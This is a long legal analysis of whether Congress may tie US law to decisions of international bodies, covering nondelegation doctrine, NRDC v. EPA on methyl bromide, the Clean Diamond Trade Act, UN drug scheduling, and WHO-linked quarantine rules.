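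The six disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts, joined only by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on it, noting that no President had used the Act for tariffs in almost fifty years and that the economic stakes were greater than in any earlier case of this kind. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case. Roberts's discussion of the doctrine therefore lacks a majority.

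The government had asked for exceptions for emergencies and for foreign affairs. Roberts refused both, writing that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine". But he limited his answer on foreign affairs to tariffs, because the Constitution gives Congress alone the power to impose them in peacetime. He accepted that Congress may want to give the President wide latitude in many other foreign policy matters, and left those for another case.

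Gorsuch wrote a long concurrence defending the doctrine as a protection for Congress's lawmaking power. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued in dissent that presidents have long needed flexibility in foreign affairs and that Congress knows this when it writes statutes, so courts should not demand unusual clarity in that area. He also found it strange that the Act would let a president block all imports from a country but not charge a small duty on them.

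Thomas proposed a different theory of delegation in a separate dissent, which no other justice joined. He argued that the nondelegation doctrine protects only a core of legislative power, the power to make rules under which the government may take away a person's life, liberty or property. He treated importing goods as a privilege outside that core, so Congress could give the President broad control over it. Gorsuch objected that this theory would let Congress hand over most of the powers listed in the Constitution.

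A treaty body's vote does not change the text of an American statute. Suppose a President banned T-40 nationwide under a general pollution law because the Commission had voted for a ban. If the ban threatened a large industry, challengers could still argue that the President needed clear authorization from Congress. A statute that named the Commission, described its decisions and set out the President's response would largely resolve this objection, but clear wording would not resolve the nondelegation question.

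### Agency, private party or event?

The Commission's decision could count as an event that triggers the law, as in *The Brig Aurora*, but a lawyer could describe almost any delegation this way. Even "Solvents are banned when the Commission bans them" makes a law depend on an event. The description is convincing only if Congress has already written the rule that the event triggers. The rule in *Currin* met this condition, because tobacco growers could decide whether it took effect in their market but could not choose its terms. Unlike a list that the Commission can extend to new chemicals, an oil-sharing duty that begins at a shortage of 7% looks like the tobacco rule, even if someone must use judgement to estimate the shortage.

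If the Commission writes part of the rule, it might count as something like an agency. The Harvard Law Review note *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* favours this approach, under which courts would apply the intelligible-principle test they use for domestic delegations. The advantage is that courts would look at the power Congress has given away. A Commission that may ban solvents only if they cause cancer at stated levels of exposure has less freedom than many federal agencies.

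The Commission, however, is not subject to the controls that apply to federal agencies. Ku (2000), in *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations*, stresses that American officials do not control the people who exercise the delegated power. The President cannot dismiss them, Congress cannot cut their salaries on its own, and American courts generally cannot review their decisions as they would an agency's. Bradley shares this concern in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003) and proposes a presumption that an international body's decisions are not self-executing.

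The tests for telling government bodies from private ones support Ku and Bradley's point about control. In 1995 the Supreme Court treated Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as part of the government for free-speech purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did so because Congress had created Amtrak by statute, for governmental objectives, and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. In 2015 the Court again treated Amtrak as governmental, this time for separation-of-powers purposes, and also considered federal control over its budget and operations. The Solvents Commission would fail most of these tests because a treaty created it and the United States appoints only one of its many commissioners.

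The Commission is not necessarily private. In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court described the private nondelegation doctrine as a bar on letting "non-governmental entities" govern, and the Commission consists of governments, although most of them are foreign. The due-process concern in *Carter Coal* also applies only partly. Commissioners do not usually own businesses that compete with Alder. But a country whose chemical firms make the main substitute for T-40 might vote for a ban to win customers for those firms, which would put Alder in much the same position as the small coal producers.

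In two other decisions, the Supreme Court upheld federal laws that relied on lawmakers outside the federal government. *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958) concerned a statute that applies a state's criminal law on federal land inside that state, including crimes the state creates later. The defendant had broken a Texas law on an air force base, and Texas had passed that law two years after Congress last enacted the federal statute. The Court reasoned that Congress was adopting state law on a continuing basis. *United States v. Mazurie* (1975) concerned a law that let an Indian tribe control liquor sales on its reservation. The Court upheld it partly because the tribe already had independent authority over its own affairs there.

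These decisions show that a dynamic reference to another government's law can be valid, but they give weaker support to laws that refer to an international body's decisions. Texas governs the land around the base and can change its laws for everyone there, and the tribe governs its own members and territory. The Solvents Commission has authority over countries that joined its treaty, but no authority of its own over a paint plant in Ohio. A defender of the law could reply that the United States agreed to the Commission's authority by treaty, as it has long recognised the authority of tribes. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

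Swaine (2004), in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations*, questions whether these delegations threaten constitutional structure. The Constitution divides power so that no single institution has too much of it. Delegating to an international body divides power further, whereas delegating to the President strengthens a branch that is already powerful. This is a good answer to the fear of presidential dominance, but a weaker one to Ku's concern about losing control over decisions, because power can be widely dispersed and still be outside the control of anyone Americans elect.

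Asking whether an American official can reject the international body's decision avoids much of this classification. If one can, and Congress has given that official a standard, the law should pass both the ordinary test and the stricter test for private bodies, however a court classifies the Commission. If no official can, the law's defender has to persuade a court either that Congress wrote the rule in advance or that an international body should be treated as leniently as an agency. This is an inference from domestic cases, since the Supreme Court has not applied either test to an international body.

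### Does the President's latitude in foreign affairs carry over?

Defenders can also point out that courts have allowed Congress to delegate more freely in foreign affairs. In 1934 Congress authorised President Roosevelt to ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He first had to consult other governments in the Americas and secure their cooperation. Prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), a year after *Schechter*, the Court upheld the law, ruling that Congress may leave the President more discretion in foreign affairs than in domestic ones.

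The Court justified this latitude on the ground that, in foreign affairs, the President negotiates with other governments, receives confidential reports from diplomats and has constitutional powers of his own. Kavanaugh's opinions in *Consumers' Research* and *Learning Resources* rest on similar grounds. An international body has none of the President's constitutional powers, and its staff do not answer to him. A court therefore seems unlikely to give the body the same latitude merely because its work is international, though no Supreme Court decision settles the point.

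The argument is much stronger if the President confirms each decision. The 1934 law is a useful precedent because it made American law depend partly on foreign governments' cooperation but left the finding and the proclamation to Roosevelt. A President who bans trade with a country after a Security Council vote is in a similar position. If the ban took effect without him, the government could still argue that he had taken part through his representative on the Council, who could have vetoed the decision. But he could not use the veto to lift the ban later.

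The subject of the rule may also matter. Under Thomas's theory, Congress could delegate widely over imports, which might help support a ban on imported T-40. But a ban on using T-40 made and sold by a domestic factory falls within the core he describes, since violators could lose liberty or property. Even for imports, his argument concerned delegation to the President, and he did not need to consider whether it extended to foreign officials.

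### The Appointments Clause

The Constitution also limits who may exercise federal power. Under the Appointments Clause, the President appoints the "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lesser officers. According to the Congressional Research Service, an officer is someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant authority under the laws of the United States. The aim is to let voters trace every such official back to someone they elected.

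Yoo (1998), in *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, applied this to the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that allows international inspectors to enter chemical plants in member states. He argued that inspectors who search American property exercise federal authority without having been appointed as the Clause requires. The same argument would apply to the Solvents Commission if its list automatically determined what counts as a federal crime. The objection would remain even if Congress told the commissioners exactly how to assess a solvent, because they would still be making the decision without a valid appointment.

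Defenders of the law reply that the commissioners are not American officers. A treaty established their positions, other governments chose most of them, and they act for all the member countries together. Their decisions create duties between those countries, and only Congress's statute turns those duties into American law. A critic would say that this reasoning would let Congress avoid the Clause by giving any federal power to a foreigner. The Congressional Research Service notes that a statute's label does not settle whether a person or entity belongs to the government, so a court would look at what the commissioners do.

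Opponents of the horse-racing Authority have made this argument about a domestic body. Their October 2024 petition, listed by SCOTUSblog, contended that Congress had given significant federal authority to people who were not properly appointed. Courts may first have to decide whether the body is governmental or private, since most Appointments Clause cases involve government posts. That question matters less for an international body if its decisions need domestic confirmation. If a properly appointed American official must examine the Commission's decision and can reject it, that official exercises the authority, and the commissioners only give advice. This solution works less well for inspectors, because they have already searched the plant by the time an American official reviews their report.

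## What have American courts and presidents done with such laws?

American courts and presidents have mostly avoided the constitutional question by reading statutes narrowly. In 2003 President George W. Bush interpreted a diamond-trade law so that he could decide for himself whether a decision of the World Trade Organization (WTO) would bring it into force. In 2006 a federal appeals court interpreted a clean-air law so that the votes of America's treaty partners were not enforceable in court. The federal drug laws follow an international body more closely, because they require an American agency to control a substance after a UN commission votes to control it. No court appears to have decided whether the Constitution allows this requirement.

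### The methyl bromide exemption

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), Judges Randolph and Edwards of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered whether decisions made under the Montreal Protocol can bind an American agency. The Protocol is a 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. One of these chemicals is methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting.

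In 1997 the countries that had joined the Protocol (its parties) agreed that developed countries would stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 2005. Many users had no comparable substitute, so the ban applies except "to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" the amounts needed for uses they agree are critical. Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to exempt critical uses to the extent consistent with the Protocol.

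In February 2003 the United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes, to cover sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked that November and called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004, where they approved 8,942 tonnes. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and imports, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties added that each country should apply the conditions they had set in 1997, which allowed new production only if the country's stocks were insufficient and users had already taken every technically and economically feasible step to reduce their needs.

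The EPA's rule of December 2004 kept to both tonnages. But it allowed the full 7,659 tonnes of new supply without subtracting existing stocks, and it let non-critical users draw on those stocks too. The agency also did not reassess whether 8,942 tonnes was the lowest feasible amount. It refused to disclose the size of the national stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the whole critical-use allocation for 2005. If the parties' conditions were binding, American growers might have needed no new methyl bromide that year.

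The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued to have the conditions enforced. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than ten deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. The court at first dismissed the case because the risk to the group's members looked trivial. On rehearing, it inferred that the rule would cause cancer in two to four of the group's nearly half a million members, which was enough to let the group sue.

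An American group wanted an American court to enforce the foreign vote, and the US government replied that everything in it except the tonnages was only exhortation. This reversed the usual pattern of the debate, in which critics of international delegation tend to imagine a company like Alder Coatings resisting such a vote.

### Were the parties' decisions "law"?

NRDC argued that the Clean Air Act requires the EPA to follow the Protocol, and that the Protocol lets the parties decide the scope of the exemption. It concluded that the parties' decisions limit the EPA's power and that a rule ignoring them was "not in accordance with law".

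Randolph, who wrote the court's opinion, thought this reading would raise serious constitutional problems. If the decisions were enforceable like statutes or regulations, either Congress had delegated lawmaking to an international body, or it had let that body amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. He did not rule that either arrangement would be unconstitutional. Courts prefer an interpretation that avoids serious constitutional doubt, and he found it far more plausible that the treaty and the statute had created "an ongoing international political commitment".

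He gave several reasons for this interpretation. Nothing in the Protocol suggests that the parties' decisions on critical uses bind national courts. The exemption clause is an "agreement to agree", which courts usually refuse to enforce even in private contracts. The decisions could not count as interpretations of the treaty, because it contains no details of the exemption to interpret. When the other parties later met to set the 2006 exemptions, they did not invoke the Protocol's non-compliance procedure against the United States, so they too seemed to regard the conditions as a matter for negotiation.

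Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France promise to conserve fossil fuel, without specifying how. Their representatives later agree on a maximum speed of 45 miles per hour on major highways. "No one would say that United States law has thus been made," he wrote. An American driver doing 60 would break no law until an American legislature or agency lowered the limit.

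Edwards agreed with the result but described the holding as "precise and limited". He considered it most important that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty. He contrasted them with a 1966 agreement among airlines, which a court had used to interpret an ambiguous phrase in the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on airline liability. He also rejected Randolph's analogy to a 1988 case, in which Congress had funded the Nicaraguan Contra rebels after the International Court of Justice ruled against American support for them. The later statute in that case overrode the earlier treaty, but no later statute had overridden the Montreal Protocol.

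Edwards also stressed that the court was not deciding whether a treaty tribunal's judgment binds American courts. The Supreme Court dealt with such a judgment two years later in *Medellín v. Texas*. *NRDC v. EPA* remains the closer precedent for a body like the Solvents Commission, because the parties to the Protocol were setting rules for future conduct rather than resolving a dispute between particular states, as a tribunal does.

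### A critic's reply

Cotter (2008), then a law student, was an early critic of the decision in *Unconstitutionally Limiting Congressional Treaty Power*. He argued that the speed-limit example leaves out the features that made NRDC's case strong. The Protocol names methyl bromide and bans it, whereas the imagined treaty never mentions speed limits. The parties to the Protocol were also deciding how much relief to give from an existing restriction, while the imagined governments create a new one. A fairer example would be a treaty that closed the highways to trucks, except for journeys the members agreed to permit.

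Cotter also objected that the court's reading makes the exemption clause pointless. If uses must be "agreed by them", meaning the parties, he argued, one country cannot set the terms alone. He added that Congress had barred any reading of the Clean Air Act that abrogates America's duty to implement the Protocol fully.

These are good objections to the court's reading of the treaty, but some of Cotter's others are weaker. He wrote that the EPA had allowed more methyl bromide than the parties had approved, but the agency stayed within both tonnages, and the dispute was about the conditions. He also relied on a sentence in the Protocol that makes certain decisions "binding on all Parties", but that sentence covers "adjustments" to the treaty's timetables, and both sides in the case accepted that the 2004 decision was not an adjustment. Even if Cotter is right about the treaty, his reading raises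 the constitutional question that the court avoided. He believed that the Constitution permits international rule-making bodies, but that has never been settled.

### What the court left open

The Clean Air Act itself contains a dynamic reference that the court did not have to rule on. Under the Protocol, the parties can adjust the phase-out timetables without an amendment or a new ratification. Congress defined the "Montreal Protocol" to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto", as well as amendments that have entered into force. The parties can therefore change the meaning of a term in an American statute without a Senate vote by adjusting a timetable.

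Courts would find it harder to dismiss adjustments as political promises than the 2004 decision, because the Protocol makes adjustments binding and Congress mentioned them by name. The 2004 decision lacked both features, which counted against NRDC. But the more clearly Congress has adopted an international decision, the less room a court has to avoid the constitutional problem through its reading of the statute. A company that challenged a rule based solely on an adjustment could force the court to decide whether Congress may refer to international decisions in this way at all.

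Congress was more cautious with methyl bromide. It told the EPA to end production on a schedule "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. Because this is a static reference, the EPA could not use the provision to follow the parties if they later brought the deadline forward. The exemption for critical uses, however, refers to the Protocol without any date.

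The legal force of the tonnages is also uncertain. Randolph wrote that the EPA's rule broke no domestic law "even if inconsistent with those agreements". Read literally, that would let the agency exceed 7,659 tonnes as well, but the EPA had not exceeded that amount. The treaty permits exemptions only to the extent that the parties allow them, and the statute permits the EPA to act only consistently with the treaty. A later court could hold that the EPA cannot grant an exemption without a decision by the parties. The parties' vote would then work like the tobacco growers' referendum in *Currin v. Wallace*.

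### Bush and the diamond scheme

Rebel groups in Africa have paid for wars by selling rough diamonds. In response, dozens of governments created the Kimberley Process, under which participating countries certify their shipments of rough diamonds and trade these diamonds only with each other. The U.S. *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003) requires the President to ban imports and exports of rough diamonds that the scheme does not cover. People who wilfully break the rules face up to ten years in prison.

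Under Section 15, the Act would take effect only when the President certified to Congress that either a suitable WTO waiver or a suitable UN Security Council decision was in effect. It would stay in effect only while such a waiver or decision continued, "as certified by the President". Congress set this condition because a country that refuses diamonds from some WTO members while accepting them from others risks breaking WTO rules, and a waiver removes that risk.

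Bush (2003) raised two constitutional objections in *Statement on Signing the Clean Diamond Trade Act*. Signing statements record how a president understands a new law and do not bind the courts. First, he wrote that the Constitution does not allow a statute to bind the President to future changes in the diamond scheme without further legislation. Second, he wrote that if section 15 required him to certify whenever a waiver or decision existed, it would raise a serious question about whether Congress had delegated legislative power to international bodies. He therefore said that he had "broad discretion" over certification and could leave an existing certification in place, whatever happened at the WTO or the Security Council.

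The second objection is weaker than the first. Congress had written the ban and the penalties, and the WTO was deciding only whether trade rules would excuse the ban. That looks much like the revived trade ban in *The Brig Aurora*. The WTO had less influence over the American rule than the Solvents Commission would have under a dynamic reference, because it could not add products to the list of banned goods. But Bush's doubt had some basis, since the trigger in section 15 was an international body's decision rather than a foreign government's trade policy.

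His solution also raised a constitutional problem, because it moved the choice from the WTO to the President without returning any of it to Congress. Section 15 contains no criteria for refusing to certify a valid waiver. The Supreme Court struck down the oil provision in *Panama Refining* for that kind of gap, but courts would probably be more tolerant here because the Act concerns foreign trade.

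The Act took effect quickly. The WTO granted its waiver on 15 May 2003, and in July Bush (2003), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Waiver Certification To Implement the Clean Diamond Trade Act*, certified the waiver until the end of 2006, noting that he was exercising his "discretion". Security Council decisions would have been a less steady trigger. According to the White House's *Presidential Letter* (2003), the UN's restrictions on diamonds from Sierra Leone had expired that June, and the Council had renewed its ban on Liberian diamonds for only one year.

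Bush dealt with his first objection in the executive order that put the Act into operation. The order, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Clean Diamond Trade* chapter, excludes any changes to the Kimberley scheme after 25 April 2003, the day he signed the Act. This changed little, because Congress had already defined the scheme by reference to a document of November 2002. But Congress had also called the scheme "an ongoing process", and the order removed any suggestion that American traders would have to follow later versions automatically. Bush still believed that he could issue regulations to match future changes.

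Domestic confirmation can also fail because officials do nothing. Bush's certification expired at the end of 2006. The WTO had extended its waiver twelve days earlier, but the notes in the U.S. Code list no new certification until October 2009. Obama (2009), in *House Document 111-67*, then certified that a waiver had been in effect since January 2003 and would last through 2012. There had been no current certification for almost three years. A trader accused of smuggling diamonds in 2008 could have argued that the Act was not in force at the time, and that a president could not revive a criminal law retroactively. The notes record two more WTO extensions, the second running to the end of 2024, but no further presidential certification.

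### From a UN vote to a drug crime

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, with the strictest controls in Schedule I. Normally, officials who want to add a drug must gather evidence, hold a formal public rule-making and make specified findings on matters such as the drug's medical uses and potential for abuse. Section 811(d)(1) of title 21 of the US Code removes these steps if US obligations under treaties in effect on 27 October 1970 require control of the drug. The Attorney General then "shall issue an order" placing it in the schedule he considers most appropriate for meeting those obligations. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) exercises this power for him.

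The main treaty concerned is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which the United States joined in 1967. A member country or the WHO can propose that the Convention cover another drug. The WHO reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of government representatives. The Commission cannot add a drug that the WHO has not recommended, but it can reject a recommendation. It decides by a simple majority of the members present and voting, so the United States has no veto. The decision binds each member country when that country receives notice of it. A country then has ninety days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, and the Council's ruling is final.

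AH-7921, a synthetic opioid, followed this route. After the WHO recommended control, the Commission added the drug to the Convention in 2015. The DEA then placed it in Schedule I of the American act without inviting public comment or making the usual findings, explaining that the Convention obliged the United States to control the drug. From the date of the DEA's order, anyone who made, sold or possessed AH-7921 without authorisation could face federal prosecution. The DEA was in the same position as the minister who must ban a solvent within thirty days of the Solvents Commission's vote.

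Two American lawyers whose work includes litigating cannabis and drug regulation cases consider the section unconstitutional. A ruling against it would help some clients in their field, but their argument deserves an answer. They treat the Commission and the WHO as outside the government, so the stricter private nondelegation doctrine applies. Congress has let these bodies determine the content of criminal law, the DEA cannot overrule them, and American voters cannot remove them. If the Commission counted as private, the section would fail because the DEA lacks the final say that *Sunshine Anthracite* requires.

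These objections draw support from Judge Ho's dissent in the Fifth Circuit case *Texas v. Rettig*, which concerned a federal health rule that relied on standards set by a private board of actuaries. Ho found three features of the rule especially offensive: it handed over substantive lawmaking power, it gave that power to a private body, and an agency made the transfer without authority from Congress. The drug provision lacks the third feature, since Congress wrote the link itself. The second is open to dispute, because the Commission's members are governments. The first is a stronger objection here than in Ho's case, because the provision leads to prison sentences.

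The two lawyers also note that in 1967 Harry Anslinger, the retired first head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, urged senators to join the Convention partly because several American groups were campaigning to legalise marijuana. He told them that the government could then "use our treaty obligations to resist legalized use of marihuana". His argument suggests that officials at home may welcome a link between domestic law and a treaty that critics describe as foreign control.

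Defenders of the section can reply that the DEA still decides which schedule to use. Congress fixed the schedules and their penalties, and the agency can choose a milder schedule if that is enough to satisfy the treaty. This discretion is real, but it may not help the defenders' case much for the most strictly controlled drugs. Critics argue that the treaty requires member states to make unauthorised possession of drugs in the Convention's own Schedule I a crime. If so, the DEA may have some choice about how severe the controls are, but it must still impose them.

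Another defence is that Congress tied the section to treaties in effect in October 1970, so no later treaty can trigger it. When Congress passed the Act, the Senate had already consented to the Single Convention, and Congress knew how the Commission could add drugs. But the date limits only which treaties count, so the Commission can still add drugs, as it did with AH-7921 forty-five years later. A static reference to a treaty can therefore include a dynamic reference to decisions made under it.

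The section's best protection may be its narrow subject and the official's narrow task. The Commission can only add or move drugs under a treaty about narcotics, and an American agency has to issue a reasoned order each time. Those limits would probably satisfy the lenient intelligible-principle test if the Commission were a domestic agency. The question would be closer under the private nondelegation doctrine, because the DEA cannot reject the Commission's decisions. The critics wrote that the section had escaped the courts' attention since 1970.

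### A phase-down written into the statute

The most recent example shows how Congress can follow a treaty without referring to an international body's decisions. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that had replaced ozone-damaging ones. Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in 2020, two years before the United States ratified the amendment. The Act caps production and consumption at 60% of a baseline from 2024 to 2028, then lowers the cap in steps to 30%, 20% and, from 2036, 15%. Companies need allowances to produce or import the gases, and the EPA divides the allowances among them.

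Choice Refrigerants, the Georgia company whose case the Supreme Court refused to hear in June 2026, argued that Congress had given the EPA no guidance on how to divide the allowances. Its lawyers, Brown, Schiraldi and colleagues, calculated in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Act reserves only about 2% of allowances for particular uses and lets the agency distribute the other 98% as it likes. They wrote that many firms depend on these allowances to survive.

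The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge. In *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Pan (2025) wrote for the court that the Act "easily passes muster". She found the necessary guidance in the Act's text, structure and history, which showed that Congress wanted the EPA to copy its earlier programmes for ozone-damaging gases. Those programmes had distributed allowances according to companies' past market shares. Brown and colleagues replied that the court had supplied a principle that Congress left out, since the Act never refers to the market-share rule in the older law.

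Two trade associations defended the Act in the Supreme Court. Dawson, Meyers and Lorenzen argued for them in *Brief in Opposition* that the case was a poor one for rethinking the nondelegation doctrine, because the Act carries out a treaty and courts are more cautious about delegation in foreign affairs. They cited *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), in which the Court upheld a statute on migratory birds because it carried out a valid treaty. That decision helps show that Congress may regulate a subject covered by a treaty, but it does not settle who may write the rules.

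According to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*, no judge of the D.C. Circuit asked for a vote on rehearing the case before it reached the Supreme Court. A victory for Choice would have had little to do with international bodies, because the company complained about power that Congress had given to the EPA, and the statute itself sets the phase-down percentages, which would stay the same even if the parties to the Protocol voted for a faster phase-down.

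### Which links have held up?

The table compares the links by how far an international decision can change American law without a new choice by an American official.

| Law | Link to the international decision | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovation and Manufacturing Act | None; Congress wrote the reductions into the statute | The D.C. Circuit upheld the EPA's power to divide allowances |
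| Clean Air Act, methyl bromide schedule | Static reference to the Protocol's schedule of 21 October 1998 | NRDC did not challenge it |
| Clean Diamond Trade Act, section 15 | The Act applies while the President certifies a WTO waiver or Security Council decision | Bush read certification as discretionary |
| Clean Air Act, critical-use conditions | The EPA may grant exemptions consistent with the Protocol | The D.C. Circuit held that the parties' decisions are not enforceable law |
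| Controlled Substances Act, section 811(d)(1) | The Attorney General must control a drug when a treaty requires it | Apparently untested |
| Clean Air Act, adjustments | The statute's definition of the Protocol includes later adjustments | Left open in *NRDC v. EPA* |

The weaker links in the table have survived, but that is little evidence about whether the stronger ones would. The D.C. Circuit upheld a statute that does not depend on an international vote, and Bush weakened the link in section 15 before any court could examine it. Critics often cite *NRDC v. EPA* first, but its holding concerns the meaning of one statute. The court's careful interpretation of the Clean Air Act suggests that it took the constitutional objection seriously, but it did not rule on that objection.

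A criminal case could provide a clearer test. A defendant charged with possessing a drug that the DEA controlled only because of a UN vote would clearly have the right to object. The court could not describe the vote as only a political commitment, because the statute requires the DEA to act on it. For the same reason, the government could not argue, as it did over methyl bromide, that the international decision had no legal force at home. It would have to defend the statute's link between the UN vote and domestic law.

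## Does a law of this kind give up national sovereignty?

A law that follows an international body's decisions rarely ends a state's legal power to decide for itself, because the legislature that passed the law can repeal it. The sovereignty objection is harder to answer when a decision takes effect within days, since repeal usually takes months or years.

Critics use the word "sovereignty" for at least three complaints. One is that the state has lost the legal power to decide, as it would if its constitution gave the Solvents Commission's bans direct effect and offered no way out. Another is that the state still has this power but cannot use it freely, because a refusal would break a treaty, anger allies or come too late. A third, made in federations, is that power has moved to a higher level, such as from Texas to Washington or from Washington to the WHO in Geneva.

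Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, describes sovereignty as four properties: authority to govern, the absence of any higher authority, independence from outsiders and a defined territory. International delegation mainly affects independence. A state can give up some independence on one subject, such as oil stocks, and keep it on all others, so critics and defenders need to specify which power the state has delegated and how it could take that power back.

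### The WHO in an American quarantine rule

Federal law lets the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) detain and examine people travelling between states if it reasonably believes they have certain infectious diseases. If they are not yet infectious, it can do so only if the disease would be likely to cause a "public health emergency" by spreading to others. In January 2017 HHS defined that phrase in a regulation, 42 C.F.R. 70.1, which lists five kinds of emergency. An American official, either the Secretary of HHS or the director of its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, decides whether two of them exist. The other three depend on the WHO. An outbreak counts as an emergency if a country has notified the WHO of it as a possible international emergency, if the WHO's Director-General has declared it an international emergency, or if the Director-General has issued formal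 recommendations about it.

In July 2022 the attorneys general of fifteen states asked HHS to delete the three WHO definitions. Their request, the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Petition for Rulemaking*, argued that no treaty required the definitions and no statute allowed them. Congress had approved WHO membership in 1948 on the understanding that it did not commit the United States to any specific legislation. The petition also argued that the authority to govern comes from the people, so giving it to a body outside the country takes it away from them altogether. The attorneys general objected most strongly to the definition based on notifications, under which a foreign government could create an American emergency by reporting a new strain of influenza. They added that the WHO had repeated Chinese propaganda early in the COVID-19 pandemic and that nobody should trust it with such decisions.

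HHS refused the request in October 2022, replying that it would continue to make "its own independent decisions" and that it included the references to the WHO to tell the public what it might consider. Texas and Oklahoma sued in January 2023. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* objected that the regulation does not read like a list of sources, because it defines an emergency as any outbreak that the Director-General determines to be one and does not mention any need for an American official to agree. The states also warned that a future HHS could start deferring to the WHO without changing the rule.

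In their March 2023 *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Complaint*, HHS's lawyers replied that the definitions were only a "predicate to action", because other laws authorise quarantine and the definitions do not require it. HHS had already rejected as "false" the claim that the WHO's health regulations diminished American sovereignty. As evidence of its independence, it pointed to its quarantines in early 2020. It quarantined about 1,100 people from Wuhan and the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* for 14 days, and later 2,000 people from another ship, the *Grand Princess*.

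Judge Terry Means dismissed the case on 18 August 2023 because the states had not shown a concrete injury. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2023), he agreed with the states that the WHO alone can determine that an emergency exists under the rule, but found that this does not automatically lead to a quarantine. The states would suffer the harm they feared only if HHS declared an emergency through one of the WHO definitions and then used that declaration alone to quarantine people, which it had never done. Means gave no opinion on whether the definitions were lawful. He dismissed the case without prejudice, so the states can sue again.

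The United States therefore kept its legal power to decide under the rule. The WHO cannot detain an American traveller or make HHS do so, but it can remove a limit on what HHS may do. Suppose the CDC wanted to detain a traveller who was infected but not yet infectious, and neither its director nor the Secretary had found an emergency. A WHO emergency declaration could supply the missing condition. The traveller would have a grievance, but mainly against HHS, an American department that had used a foreign finding to widen its own powers.

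The claim about the states' own powers is weaker. The attorneys general argued that HHS had given an international organisation the "police power", the general power to protect health and safety, which the states had never given up. But federal quarantine powers rest on a 1944 statute, which leaves state health laws in force unless they conflict with federal action. Means noted that even if HHS deleted the three definitions that mention the WHO, it could still quarantine residents of Texas under the other two. Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, came close to conceding this in his office's announcement of the suit, *Drummond sues Biden administration over emergency health powers delegated to WHO* (2023). He said that only the United States government should be able to declare a health emergency and use the resulting powers.

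The states' best argument was that HHS, not Congress, had put the WHO into the rule. The states cited appeals court decisions that forbid agencies to delegate their decisions to outsiders without authority from Congress. That argument would have failed if Congress had written the same definitions into the statute, but the WHO would have had the same influence over American quarantine. Someone who objects to that influence therefore needs a reason that does not depend on which American institution allowed it.

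The rule still appears to be in force. Section 70.1 remains in the list of current sections in HHS's *42 CFR Part 70*, and CDC's May 2026 quarantine rule, *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2026), changed a different part of the regulations. The wording of the definition could still have changed.

### Rejecting the WHO's rules and leaving the WHO

HHS took a very different view of the WHO under President Trump. On 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, the United States rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations that the World Health Assembly had adopted on 1 June 2024. Had it not done so, the amendments would have bound the United States even though it was already leaving the WHO. In a joint statement that HHS published, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the amendments risked "unwarranted interference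 with our national sovereign right to make health policy". They objected to vague terms, a larger role for the WHO in emergencies and the lack of public input.

The accompanying HHS press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), went further and claimed that the amended Regulations would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. This is wrong, because the amendments left the Director-General's recommendations non-binding. The joint statement's complaint about "undue influence" is easier to defend, because it concerns how free governments are in practice. A government that ignores the WHO during a pandemic may have to explain itself to frightened voters and trading partners, even if it breaks no law.

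The rejection also shows how much legal power the United States had kept. It could refuse the amendments without any other country's consent, and it had more than thirteen months to do so. The procedure does burden governments that are slow or distracted, since silence counts as acceptance.

Trump had begun the withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14155. According to an HHS fact sheet, the United States left on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives three reasons: the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from the political influence of member states. Sovereignty was not among them, but Kennedy described the withdrawal as "protecting American sovereignty", according to RNZ (2026). The WHO replied that it had never recommended lockdowns or mandates for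 masks or vaccines, and had left those decisions to governments.

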